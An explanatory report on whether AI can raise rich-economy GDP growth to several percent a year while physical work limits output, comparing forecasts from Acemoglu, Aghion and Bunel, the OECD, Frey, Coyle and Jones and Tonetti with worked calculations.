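# Can AI raise GDP growth to several percent a year while physical work limits the economy?

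## What growth of several percent a year means, and how digital and physical work differ

Economic growth is the rise in what an economy produces. Statisticians measure it with gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all goods and services a country produces in a year, corrected for price changes to give real GDP. If a country's GDP in current prices rises by 5 percent while prices rise by 3 percent, its real GDP has grown by about 2 percent. Economists disagree widely about how fast real GDP will grow in the coming decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) is making work at a computer much cheaper, but it is unclear how far that can raise output in an economy that also depends on hauling freight, pouring concrete and lifting hospital patients.

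Real GDP can grow because a country makes more things or better ones. In an explainer for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson gives the examples of more food and clothes, and of the same number of phones and laptops at a higher quality.

In this report, "several percent a year" means that a rich economy's total real GDP grows by 4 percent or more a year for at least ten years. People often confuse total growth with growth per person. Total growth is roughly population growth plus growth in GDP per person, so if the population grows by 0.5 percent a year, GDP per person has to grow by about 3.5 percent a year for total growth to reach 4 percent.

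Two measures of productivity come up constantly in the argument. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. A bakery that bakes the same bread in fewer hours has raised its labour productivity, whether it did so by buying a second oven or by scheduling the old one better. Total factor productivity (TFP) separates the two cases: it is output relative to all the labour and capital in use, so the second oven counts as an extra input and only the better schedule counts as a gain. Economists calculate TFP growth as a remainder:

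growth of output = (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labour's share × growth of hours) + TFP growth

Suppose labour earns 60 percent of income and capital 40 percent, hours rise by 1 percent and the stock of capital by 3 percent. The extra inputs add 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8 points of growth. If output rises by 3 percent, the remaining 1.2 points are TFP growth, while labour productivity (output per hour) rises by 2 percent. More labour and capital can raise output for a time, but the usual conclusion of growth accounting, which *AI and the Economy* (2026) restates, is that long-run growth depends mainly on productivity. A forecast for TFP growth is smaller than the matching forecast for GDP growth because firms tend to invest more when productivity rises, and that investment also adds to output.

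### The American record

The United States is the usual benchmark because it has been among the richest countries for more than a century and could not grow simply by copying richer ones. Charles Jones's survey *The Facts of Economic Growth* reports that US GDP per person rose nearly 17-fold, from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, an average of around 2 percent a year. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Comparing Economies Across Time and Space* gives 1.9 percent for 1900 to 2013.

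The Depression and the Second World War show up as large swings around the line, but the great inventions are much harder to see. Electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet all arrived during those 150 years, and several of them made research more productive, yet the long-run growth rate stayed the same. *The Conversable Economist*, an economics blog, suggests that perhaps the economy needed all those inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent. If so, AI could be as important as electricity and still not raise the growth rate. The historical record cannot settle whether AI will affect growth as earlier inventions did, and Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed growth up.

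A rich country can grow by more than 4 percent a year. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the spread of the internet added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s, raising it to around 5 percent a year. This faster growth lasted a few years, well short of a decade.

### What the percentages add up to

Small differences in growth rates lead to large differences in the size of an economy over time, because each year's growth builds on the last. Dividing 70 by the annual percentage growth rate gives roughly the number of years an economy takes to double, so at 2 percent it takes about 35 years. This rule of 70 is less accurate at high rates, so the table gives exact figures.

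| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years (today = 1) | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4% | 18 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| 7% | 10 | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 | 2,600 |

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend reading such a table backwards, first deciding how much richer the country will be in 15 years and then calculating the growth rate. Predicting that Americans will be twice as rich by then sounds bold, but it implies growth of 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Moll and Imas doubt that double-digit growth will come within 10 to 15 years, but they call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline and "already massive".

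Forecasts tend to overlook that growth will not jump from 2 percent to its new rate overnight. If growth is slow at the start, it must be faster later to reach the same income by the same date. For example, if income per person grows 2 percent a year for the next five years, it must then grow about 6 percent a year for ten years to double within fifteen years.

Forecasts cover nearly the whole range of growth rates in the table and extend below it. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, found claims ranging from an extra 0.1 percentage points a year, from the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, to total growth of more than 20 percent, from the research group Epoch AI. Davidson uses the term "explosive growth" only for 30 percent a year, which would double world output every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30, as it does now.

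### A one-time gain and lasting growth

A new technology can make a country richer without permanently raising its growth rate. Suppose AI eventually lets the economy produce 20 percent more than it otherwise would, and firms take ten years to put it fully to use. If income per person would otherwise have grown 2 percent a year, it grows about 3.9 percent a year over that decade, a gain of 1.9 points ((1.039/1.02)^10 ≈ 1.2). In the eleventh year growth returns to 2 percent, but income stays 20 percent higher than it would have been without AI.

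This is a level gain. Its effect on annual growth depends on the speed of adoption. The same 20 percent adds 3.7 points a year if spread over five years, but only 0.9 if spread over twenty. After 30 years, a country with the level gain is about 2.2 times as rich as at the start, while a country that kept growing at 3.9 percent throughout is 3.1 times as rich. The two countries' growth figures are indistinguishable for the first ten years. With a little population growth, the level gain would also pass the test of 4 percent for ten years, so it helps to check what any forecast shows for year eleven.

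Several of the best-known estimates are of the total rise in the level of GDP, not its annual growth rate. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports Acemoglu's estimate that AI raises US GDP by less than 2 percent in total over ten years, which is under 0.2 points a year. An illustrative calculation by Jones, summarised by the Conversable Economist, gives a 19 percent rise in GDP if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which would probably take decades.

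Growth lasts only if something keeps improving and its improvements keep spreading to the rest of the economy. Computer programs keep improving. Whether their improvements spread depends on the other work the economy needs, much of which is physical.

### Digital work and physical work

Cognitive work is work that a person could do remotely on a computer, such as writing code, checking an insurance claim or planning a delivery route. Physical work means moving, making, repairing or handling things or people on site. Many jobs mix the two. A nurse, for example, writes notes and also turns patients.

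Digital and physical work scale very differently. A program that plans delivery routes is expensive to write, but each additional copy costs almost nothing apart from the chips and electricity that run it. When the developer finds a better method, an update can reach every user overnight.

A factory has to build each van that drives the route out of steel, glass and rubber, and the thousandth van still uses about as much material as the hundredth. A better design helps only those who buy a new van. Each van also needs fuel, tyres, repairs and somewhere to park, and a van in Ohio can't serve a customer in Oregon.

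Amazon has used both physical and digital work to expand what its warehouse robots can do. Building up a fleet of one million robots took 13 years, from its 2012 purchase of Kiva Systems, a maker of wheeled robots that carry shelves, to June 2025, when the millionth robot arrived at a warehouse in Japan, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026). Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) reports that Amazon credits DeepFleet, its set of AI models for directing robot traffic, with cutting the fleet's travel time by 10 percent. That improvement required no new robots, but it allows the existing fleet to make at most about a ninth more trips. To go beyond that, Amazon needs more robots, and it is building factories in Texas and Indiana to make them.

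Physical products also fail more slowly and at greater expense. In October 2025, Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms. By February 2026, it had added a note to the announcement, Greenawalt (2025), *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*, to report that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations but would keep the underlying technology.

### One order, from click to doorstep

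When a customer orders a bottle of shampoo online, software ranks the search results, takes the payment, screens for fraud and chooses a warehouse that has the bottle in stock, with hardly any human help. Better AI can improve each of these first steps, but they already take only seconds.

Then a person or a machine has to fetch the bottle. In Amazon's newer warehouses, a flat robot drives under a shelf unit, lifts it and carries it to a worker. This mature automation works because Amazon designed the building around it and because the robot only has to lift the shelf unit, not grip the items on it.

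Taking the bottle off the shelf is much harder for a machine. Amazon has more than a million robots, but only a few thousand are arms that can handle goods or packages, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), which cites an interview with the head of the company's robotics business. The most advanced arm, Vulcan, has force sensors that give it a sense of touch, and it reaches into crowded compartments. From January to March 2025 it tried to pick 5,157 items and succeeded with 4,690, or 90.9 percent. Separately, about 19 percent of requests went to people because the system could not plan the pick. If the attempts were the requests left over after those planning failures, the arm completed a little under three-quarters of all requests. Each failure can also send a whole shelf on an extra trip. These figures are more than a year old and Amazon has kept developing the arm, but it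 does not plan to extend Vulcan's use until 2027.

Automation is further along in packing and sorting. *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026) describes automated packaging machines working alongside employees at a site in Kent, Washington, that can handle a million items a day. An arm called Robin lifts finished packages off a conveyor belt and sets them on small mobile robots. A warehouse manager quoted in Realtid's *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* estimates that one Robin does the sorting work of two to seven people. Huxiu reports that learning from recorded grasps raised Robin's success rate from 92.28 to 93.73 percent, which cuts failures by about a fifth.

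People still load the long-haul trucks, fitting boxes together to use the space, although Amazon is looking into automating that too. They also deal with problems such as crushed boxes and wrong labels. A truck then takes the shampoo to its city, and a van takes it to its street. AI can plan both routes, and self-driving systems may come to do the driving, but people must still build and maintain the vehicles and carry the parcel to the right door.

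If every digital step in this chain became free and instantaneous, the customer would hardly notice, because the picking, loading and driving would cost the same as now. Robots do help with that work. By Amazon's own figures, its newer, more automated centres are about 25 percent more productive. The gain is useful, but it spreads only as each building is automated.

### The question and four answers

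Can a rich economy grow by 4 percent or more a year for at least ten years when AI quickly makes cognitive work cheap, but physical work gets cheaper only as fast as people can build and install machines? There are four main answers.

- AI will add less than one percentage point a year, according to economists such as Acemoglu, who expects under 0.1 points of extra TFP growth a year over a decade.
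- Growth will speed up, but slowly, in the view of Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, because tasks that nobody has automated hold back total output however cheap the others become.
- Automating computer work alone could be enough for 4 percent or more, a possibility that Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, carry furthest in a scenario where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15 percent a year.
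- Robots will take over the physical work as well and growth could then pass 30 percent a year, an outcome that Davidson, and separately Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, consider a serious possibility.

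## The view that AI adds less than one percentage point

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025) gives the lowest of these forecasts. It estimates that AI will change about 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks within ten years and cut the cost of those tasks by about 15 percent. Multiplying the two gives a rise in TFP of about 0.7 percent over the whole decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. AI could add several points a year only if one of these numbers is far too low or if multiplying them is the wrong method.

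### Hulten's theorem

The multiplication relies on a result in growth theory called Hulten's theorem, after the economist Charles Hulten. When one task becomes slightly cheaper to do, TFP in the whole economy rises by the saving times the task's cost share:

rise in TFP ≈ task's cost share × fall in the task's cost

Suppose bookkeeping makes up 5 percent of all costs in an economy, and new software makes it 10 percent cheaper. The economy can now produce the same output with 0.5 percent less labour and capital, so TFP rises by 0.5 percent, and the labour and capital saved can be used elsewhere. In a competitive economy, the gain doesn't depend on which industries do the bookkeeping or who buys from whom, because the cost share already reflects how much the economy relies on the task.

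The theorem explains why even a very large improvement in a small task raises GDP only a little. However, it is exact only for small changes. Once a task becomes much cheaper, its share of costs changes, and the formula is no longer reliable.

### Acemoglu's four numbers

The first number is the share of GDP in tasks that AI could speed up considerably. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues judged whether a large language model could significantly cut the time needed for each task in O*NET, an American database of what each occupation involves. Tasks that make up 19.9 percent of GDP met that standard.

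Firms won't use AI for all of those tasks, because in some cases the system would cost more than the labour it saves. To estimate the share they would automate, Acemoglu uses a 2024 study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues on computer vision, software that interprets images. They estimated that automation would save American firms money on only 23 percent of the tasks that vision systems could do.

The third number, a 27 percent saving in labour costs, is the average of the results of two experiments. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that ChatGPT cut the time professionals needed for writing tasks by 40 percent, and Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant raised the output of customer support agents by 14 percent. Acemoglu left out an experiment in which programmers finished 56 percent faster because he considered its task too narrow.

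Finally, labour accounts for only 57 percent of the cost of these tasks, and the rest goes to capital such as computers and offices. Multiplying the four numbers gives the level gain after ten years:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 percent

### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and got 0.68 percentage points of TFP growth a year, almost ten times the earlier estimate.

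| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where AI pays within ten years | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| Extra TFP growth per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 9.7 |

The exposed share accounts for about half of the gap, and it is the input for which Aghion and Bunel have the weaker evidence. Their 60 percent comes from a study of the abilities each job requires, not its separate tasks. The study counted the share of tasks, which they assume is close to the share of GDP. Another study, which went task by task, found 18.5 percent for advanced countries, close to Acemoglu's figure.

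They have the stronger case on the second input. The 23 percent estimate used the prices of the time, so applying it to a ten-year forecast assumes that AI systems get no cheaper. Computing costs had been falling by about 22 percent a year, and at that rate vision systems would pay for themselves in about half of the exposed tasks after ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would be about 80 percent.

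The third input depends on which experiments to average. Aghion and Bunel add back the results for programmers and, for support agents, use the gain reached after a few months, about 25 percent.

Using the lowest and highest plausible values for each input, they get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. A cruder method, which assumes that AI will raise productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s or computers did in the United States around 2000, gives 0.8 to 1.3 points. They too expect the gain from adoption to be temporary.

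### The OECD's estimates

OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) calculated the gains from AI sector by sector and then added them up. In *Miracle or Myth?*, they estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth over ten years, which corresponds to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth.

Their total has three parts. Each sector gains directly from using AI and indirectly when its suppliers become cheaper. The third part, the Baumol effect, reduces the total. If AI improves finance and software much faster than construction and care, prices in finance and software fall, and a growing share of spending goes to the sectors that have hardly improved. In one scenario, firms combine AI with robots, so manual work also benefits and the overall gain is larger.

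Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, extended the estimates to seven large rich countries. They replaced the share of tasks where AI would be profitable with three forecasts of how many firms will use AI regularly in their core business. The slow forecast assumes AI will spread as electricity did, the medium one as computers and the internet did, and the fast one as mobile phones did. Under these forecasts, 30 to 60 percent of firms in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany will use AI this way by 2034.

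One paper assumes that AI makes exposed tasks 30 percent more productive. It doesn't multiply that gain by labour's share, because a worker who finishes a report sooner also frees up the desk and the computer sooner. Leaving out labour's share makes the result about 1.75 times as large as it would be with Acemoglu's method.

AI is estimated to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in the United States and the United Kingdom, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan. The countries differ because the sectors most exposed to AI produce about a quarter of value added in the United States, but only about 15 percent in Japan, Italy and Germany. AI can speed up 50 to 80 percent of the tasks in finance, software and professional services, compared with about 10 to 30 percent in farming, mining and construction.

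The most recent estimate for the United States is higher. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, modelled 65 industries and estimated that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth. They found the Baumol effect to be small if customers readily switch to whatever becomes cheaper, or if workers and capital can move freely between industries.

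The second condition means that workers leave the industries where AI has helped most. Filippucci, Gal and Schief, in *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"*, show why this helps. If AI made accountants far more productive and they all stayed in accounting, the price of accounting would have to fall sharply for customers to buy the extra output. The country gains more if some of them move into work that customers still want more of.

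The economist Jonathan Haskel gets similar results with a different method, based on past investment in software and other intangible assets. The abstract of his talk, MS2Discovery's *AI as an Innovation*, gives a central estimate of up to 1 percentage point of labour productivity growth a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe. These would be large gains by recent standards. Labour productivity in the G7 countries grew by only 0.6 percent a year from 2014 to 2023, according to an OECD report quoted in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026).

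### Checking AI's work takes time

The formula needs a figure for how much AI saves on each task, and *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) argues that this saving will stay small even as AI improves. Spreadsheets and search engines made it faster to calculate and to find information, and people could rely on the results. A spreadsheet could contain a wrong input, but it did the arithmetic correctly. AI produces finished text or code, and its mistakes can look convincing, so someone with expert knowledge has to check the work. That knowledge is what AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls the added work of checking the "verification tax".

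Suppose a lawyer needs an hour to draft a letter. With AI, drafting takes 5 minutes and checking takes 30, so the lawyer saves 25 minutes. A model that drafted the letter instantly would save only 5 minutes more. The saving can't exceed half the original time unless checking gets faster or clients stop asking for the letter to be checked.

Frey cites evidence that AI helps less where mistakes are harder to spot. Customer support agents, who handle standard questions, became 14 percent more productive with AI. In a randomised trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers working on their own software projects took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. In 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a court motion with invented citations, which the opposing lawyers noticed.

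The programming trial tested the tools of early 2025, so its result may not apply to current ones. The 14 percent gain for support agents already accounts for the time they spent checking, so subtracting the verification tax from Acemoglu's figures would count that time twice. Frey's argument is stronger against forecasts that apply gains from simple tasks to medicine, law and engineering. It also assumes that people will keep doing the checking. He accepts that AI speeds up work whose output is easy to test.

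Frey doesn't give his own growth estimate, but he thinks we would be lucky if AI matched the computer boom. Filippucci and colleagues cite estimates that computers and related technology added about 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth in the mid-1990s. Frey's ceiling is therefore well above Acemoglu's figure and close to the top of the OECD's range.

### Cheap things take up a small share of spending

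Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, thinks most forecasts cover only what AI can supply, not what people will want from it. In her post for the Bennett School of Public Policy, she argues that growth comes from meeting needs people still have, and that a problem stops driving growth once it is solved.

Coyle's best example is light. In the mid-nineteenth century a person had to work three hours to pay for one hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth century it took less than half a second. Light became more than 20,000 times cheaper, but people didn't buy enough to keep spending on it high. Electricity generation is now about 2 percent of British GDP and printing 0.5 percent, although the economy could not do without either. She expects the same to happen to cognitive work that AI makes cheap, while spending moves towards things such as trust and human relationships.

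In terms of Hulten's theorem, the cost share shrinks as the task gets cheaper, so each further improvement adds less to TFP. The total gain can still be large, even if the task ends up as a small share of GDP. Households that no longer had to work three hours for an hour of light could spend their time and money on other things, and real GDP counts both the light and the other things. Coyle's argument makes endless growth from AI alone unlikely, but it doesn't give a number for the next ten years.

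### Newer models and larger gains

The inputs to these estimates are old. The exposure ratings describe language models as of 2023, in some cases with extra software built around them. The seven experiments that Filippucci and colleagues review ran between 2020 and 2023, before the much more capable models of 2025 and 2026. The table shows the formula's results for higher inputs, with labour's share held at 57 percent.

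| Inputs | Exposed | AI pays | Saving | Extra TFP growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.07 points |
| Higher exposure only | 60% | 23% | 27% | 0.21 points |
| Every task exposed | 100% | 23% | 27% | 0.35 points |
| Aghion and Bunel's main case | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.68 points |
| Aghion and Bunel's highest case | 68% | 80% | 40% | 1.24 points |

Better models don't change the result much if they only increase the share of tasks AI can help with. Even if AI could help with every task in the economy, including physical ones, the gain would be only 0.35 points a year under Acemoglu's other assumptions. For the gain to exceed one point, AI would also have to be worth using in most of those tasks and save a good deal of time in each.

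The highest case nearly contradicts this view. In the OECD's estimates, labour productivity grows by about one and a half times as much as TFP, so 1.24 points of TFP growth would mean about 1.9 points of labour productivity growth. That would raise an economy's annual growth from 2 percent to nearly 4 percent for ten years. The lowest estimates therefore hold only if firms are slow to adopt AI or save little when they do.

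The formula also treats time savings incorrectly. A worker who needs 40 percent less time per task can do 67 percent more tasks in an hour (1/0.6 ≈ 1.67), but Acemoglu counts this as a 40 percent gain, as do Aghion and Bunel. Filippucci and colleagues point out that this shortcut makes little difference for small savings but understates the gain from large ones. Correcting it raises Acemoglu's estimate only from 0.07 to about 0.08 percentage points a year, and Aghion and Bunel's from 0.68 to nearly 0.9.

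The formula becomes inaccurate when the gains are very large. In Aghion and Bunel's main case, the labour that AI affects makes up about 17 percent of all costs (0.60 × 0.50 × 0.57). If AI made that work 90 percent cheaper over ten years, simple multiplication would give a gain of 15 percent. If the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions (σ = 0), total costs fall by about 15 percent, so the same resources produce 18 percent more. If people buy so much more of the cheaper work that it keeps its 17 percent share of spending (σ = 1), the gain is 48 percent. TFP would therefore grow by between 1.7 and 4 percent a year, depending on how easily the cheaper work can replace other work.

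History suggests that the higher figure is too optimistic. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019) estimates that the growing weight of sectors with slow productivity growth reduced American TFP growth by a total of 20 percentage points between 1948 and 2014, or about 0.3 points a year.

Hulten's theorem also assumes that AI makes existing work cheaper and changes nothing else. Potlogea and Ho treat AI as additional workers, whose number grows as firms buy more chips. In their model, the economy can grow by more than 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, the same share of the economy that AI changes in Aghion and Bunel's main case. With obstacles such as cautious investors and workers who can't change jobs, growth is still 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho consider their model's default forecast for the next few years far too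 aggressive, and the model leaves out the slow spread of technology through firms and the robots that manual work would need.

The economist Tyler Cowen objects in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that Acemoglu's ten-year limit also excludes gains from better science, which may take longer to arrive. If large gains came in years 10 to 15, Cowen would call the paper misleading even though its forecast was literally correct. Aghion and Bunel leave out AI's effect on research too. They think it could raise growth permanently, but they don't estimate by how much. They also note that experiments slow research, since AI can suggest millions of new materials but scientists still have to test them.

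## The view that unautomated tasks slow the acceleration

Testing the materials that AI suggests is a weak link, a necessary task that nobody has automated and that limits total output. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti apply this idea to the whole American economy. Unlike Acemoglu, they let automation speed up research as well as production. They find that growth accelerates, but usually slowly, because output depends on the tasks that people still do.

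In 1993, Michael Kremer modeled the idea that one weak part can limit the whole. He was partly inspired by the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts. Record cold had made the shuttle's rubber seals brittle, and their failure destroyed the craft. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) applied the same reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, arguing that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Jones gives the example of a desktop computer, which has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s. It can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

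Weak links need not be physical. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, and negotiating a delicate business deal. Two people could negotiate that deal by video call.

Jones and Tonetti call their paper preliminary, and its numbers have changed with each version. The formulas and results below come from version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026, unless another version is named.

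### How a scarce task limits output

In the model, the economy produces output by combining many tasks. Machines can fully replace workers within any task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. But one task is a poor replacement for another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily tasks can replace each other. At σ = 0, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs two wheels and one frame. Above 1, the economy could still produce output if any single task went undone.

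Leaving aside the weight that each task carries, total output Y depends on the output of the separate tasks (Y₁, Y₂ and so on) like this:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

The formula is easiest to read at σ = 0.5, where the inner power is −1 and the equation becomes

1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …

If a delivery firm has two tasks, planning routes and driving, and each has an output of 10, then 1/Y = 0.1 + 0.1, so Y = 5. If AI makes the output of planning infinite, its term falls to zero and Y rises to 10. Y can't rise further because the output of driving is still 10. The same happens at any σ below 1, because the inner power is then negative and infinity raised to a negative power is zero. At σ = 1 or above, infinite output of one task makes total output infinite.

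Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which they support with estimates of how well machines and labour replace each other.

The list of tasks in the model is fixed, and inventions provide new ways of doing them. For example, farmers tilled the soil first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti chose this set-up because adding a new necessary task to an economy with σ below 1 could reduce output by creating another potential weak link. The model therefore leaves out entirely new goods, but a version they tried that includes them gave many of the same predictions.

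### What the economy gains when some tasks become free

If AI does a group of tasks infinitely well, and those tasks now make up a share s of all costs, how much does GDP rise?

In a competitive economy, each group of tasks contributes its cost share to the sum inside the brackets of the production function. The tasks that AI takes over contribute s, and the rest contribute 1 − s. When the output of AI's tasks becomes infinite, their part of the sum vanishes, and the sum shrinks to 1 − s of its old size. Raising this to the outer power gives

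new GDP / old GDP = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1)) = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 the power is 1, so GDP rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). For a small group of tasks, that gain is almost exactly the group's cost share. Below 0.5, the gain is smaller than the cost share even though the tasks have become free.

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which is about 2 percent of GDP, and then to all cognitive labour. Workers receive about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one third.

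| | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite software (s = 2%) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Infinite cognitive labour (s = 1/3) | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| The cognitive gain spread over 15 years | 1.2 points a year | 2.7 points a year | 8.5 points a year |

The paper prints 18 percent for cognitive labour at σ = 0.3, but the formula gives 1.5^(0.3/0.7) ≈ 1.19.

The choice of σ matters far more for cognitive work than for software. If AI took over all cognitive work within 15 years, an economy that would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year would grow by about 3.2 percent a year at σ = 0.3. Reaching 4 percent would require a σ of about 0.42, or 0.32 if the change took only ten years, because a given gain would be spread over fewer years. In every case, the gain is a one-time increase in the level of output.

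The gain also depends on how much of the economy counts as cognitive work. Jones's essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, as reported by Conversable Economist, also gives a rise of 19 percent, but with cognitive labour accounting for half of all inputs. The formula gives that result at σ = 0.2. At σ = 0.3, GDP would rise by 35 percent with the same share.

The formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed. Under this assumption, an accountant whose work AI has taken over stops adding to output instead of becoming an electrician or a nurse. In practice, scarcity would raise pay in the remaining tasks and attract people to them. Jones gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, yet there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job.

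In Jones and Tonetti's example, cognitive and other labour earn the same total pay, so moving every displaced worker would roughly double the labour in the remaining jobs. By a rough calculation, if the contribution of machines and buildings stayed the same, GDP would then rise by about 48 percent instead of 19 percent at σ = 0.3, and by 100 percent instead of 50 percent at σ = 0.5. A 48 percent rise over 15 years would add 2.7 points a year to growth. This overestimates the gain, because it assumes that newcomers are as productive as the people already doing the work, and few accountants could do an electrician's job. Still, the low figures in the table come partly from assuming that workers don't move to other kinds of work, and not only from weak links.

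Output does not rise here at σ = 0 because of the same assumption, which keeps labour and capital from moving to other work. In the example based on Aghion and Bunel's figures, output rose by 18 percent even at σ = 0 because the labour and capital that AI freed did move.

### Where past growth came from

The formula applies to a single point in time. To estimate growth over decades, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines take over tasks and how quickly they improve at them, so they looked at how automation has contributed to American growth since 1950.

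A firm gains almost nothing at first when it replaces a worker with a machine, because firms switch at about the point where the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps getting better and the worker hardly does. As Jones and Tonetti put it, a college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting matrices today than one was in 1950. If the machine improves by 3.6 percent a year relative to the worker, after 20 years it does the task at half the worker's cost.

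This gives them a simple way to split up TFP growth:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement)

The baseline is how fast TFP would grow if machines improved no faster than people. In American private business, TFP grew 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023, and capital earned 35 percent of income. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, which accounts for about 1.3 points of TFP growth (0.35 × 3.6). Subtracting this from 1.2 leaves a baseline of about zero, at most −0.1 percent a year.

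They then ask what would have happened if firms had stopped automating more tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87 percent of later TFP growth, or about 1 point of the 1.2, would have disappeared, so growth depended on continued automation as well as better machines. By 2023 the machines' tasks would have become so cheap that they accounted for very little spending, like electric light in Coyle's example, and capital's share of income would have been close to zero instead of the actual 42 percent.

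Jones and Tonetti did the same for individual industries, freezing automation in 1987. Car making would have lost at least 57 percent of its TFP growth, retail and software 50 percent, and computer manufacturing 20 percent. These losses are smaller partly because they had less time to build up. The calculation assumes that engineers would have improved the machines just as quickly with fewer uses for them, which Jones and Tonetti acknowledge may not be true.

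They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks in which labour is most expensive. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, and tasks people find easy tend to be hard for them. Walking, vision and dexterity evolved over millions of years, so it is hard to build machines that do better. If the paradox holds, much of the work that remains will be physical.

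### How ChatGPT measured automation

There are no official statistics on what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti estimated it with Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports. They had also considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry. They asked Deep Research to list 100 to 150 tasks that had been essential to an industry throughout the period, then asked what fraction of each task was automated in selected years and took a simple average.

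The answers suggest that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

The method is still rough. The printed instructions for the car industry tell ChatGPT to consider the fraction of farms that have automated each task, apparently a leftover from the agriculture version. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the instructions and repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary.

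The accounting depends heavily on these answers. Halving the automation rate lowers the minimum estimate of machines' lead over people from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The baseline could then be as high as 1.1 points, nearly all of TFP growth. Because these are bounds, automation could still have contributed more, but the evidence would no longer show it. The paper gives no figure for lost growth in this case.

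Changing σ has a smaller effect. At σ = 0.1, freezing automation in 1950 would still have reduced TFP growth by at least 57 percent. At σ = 0.5 the reduction is 134 percent, so TFP would have fallen.

Earlier versions gave different totals. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the loss at essentially all TFP growth and named their use of ChatGPT as the main weakness of the results. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of their February talk, Balsinde says automation accounts for around half of past growth.

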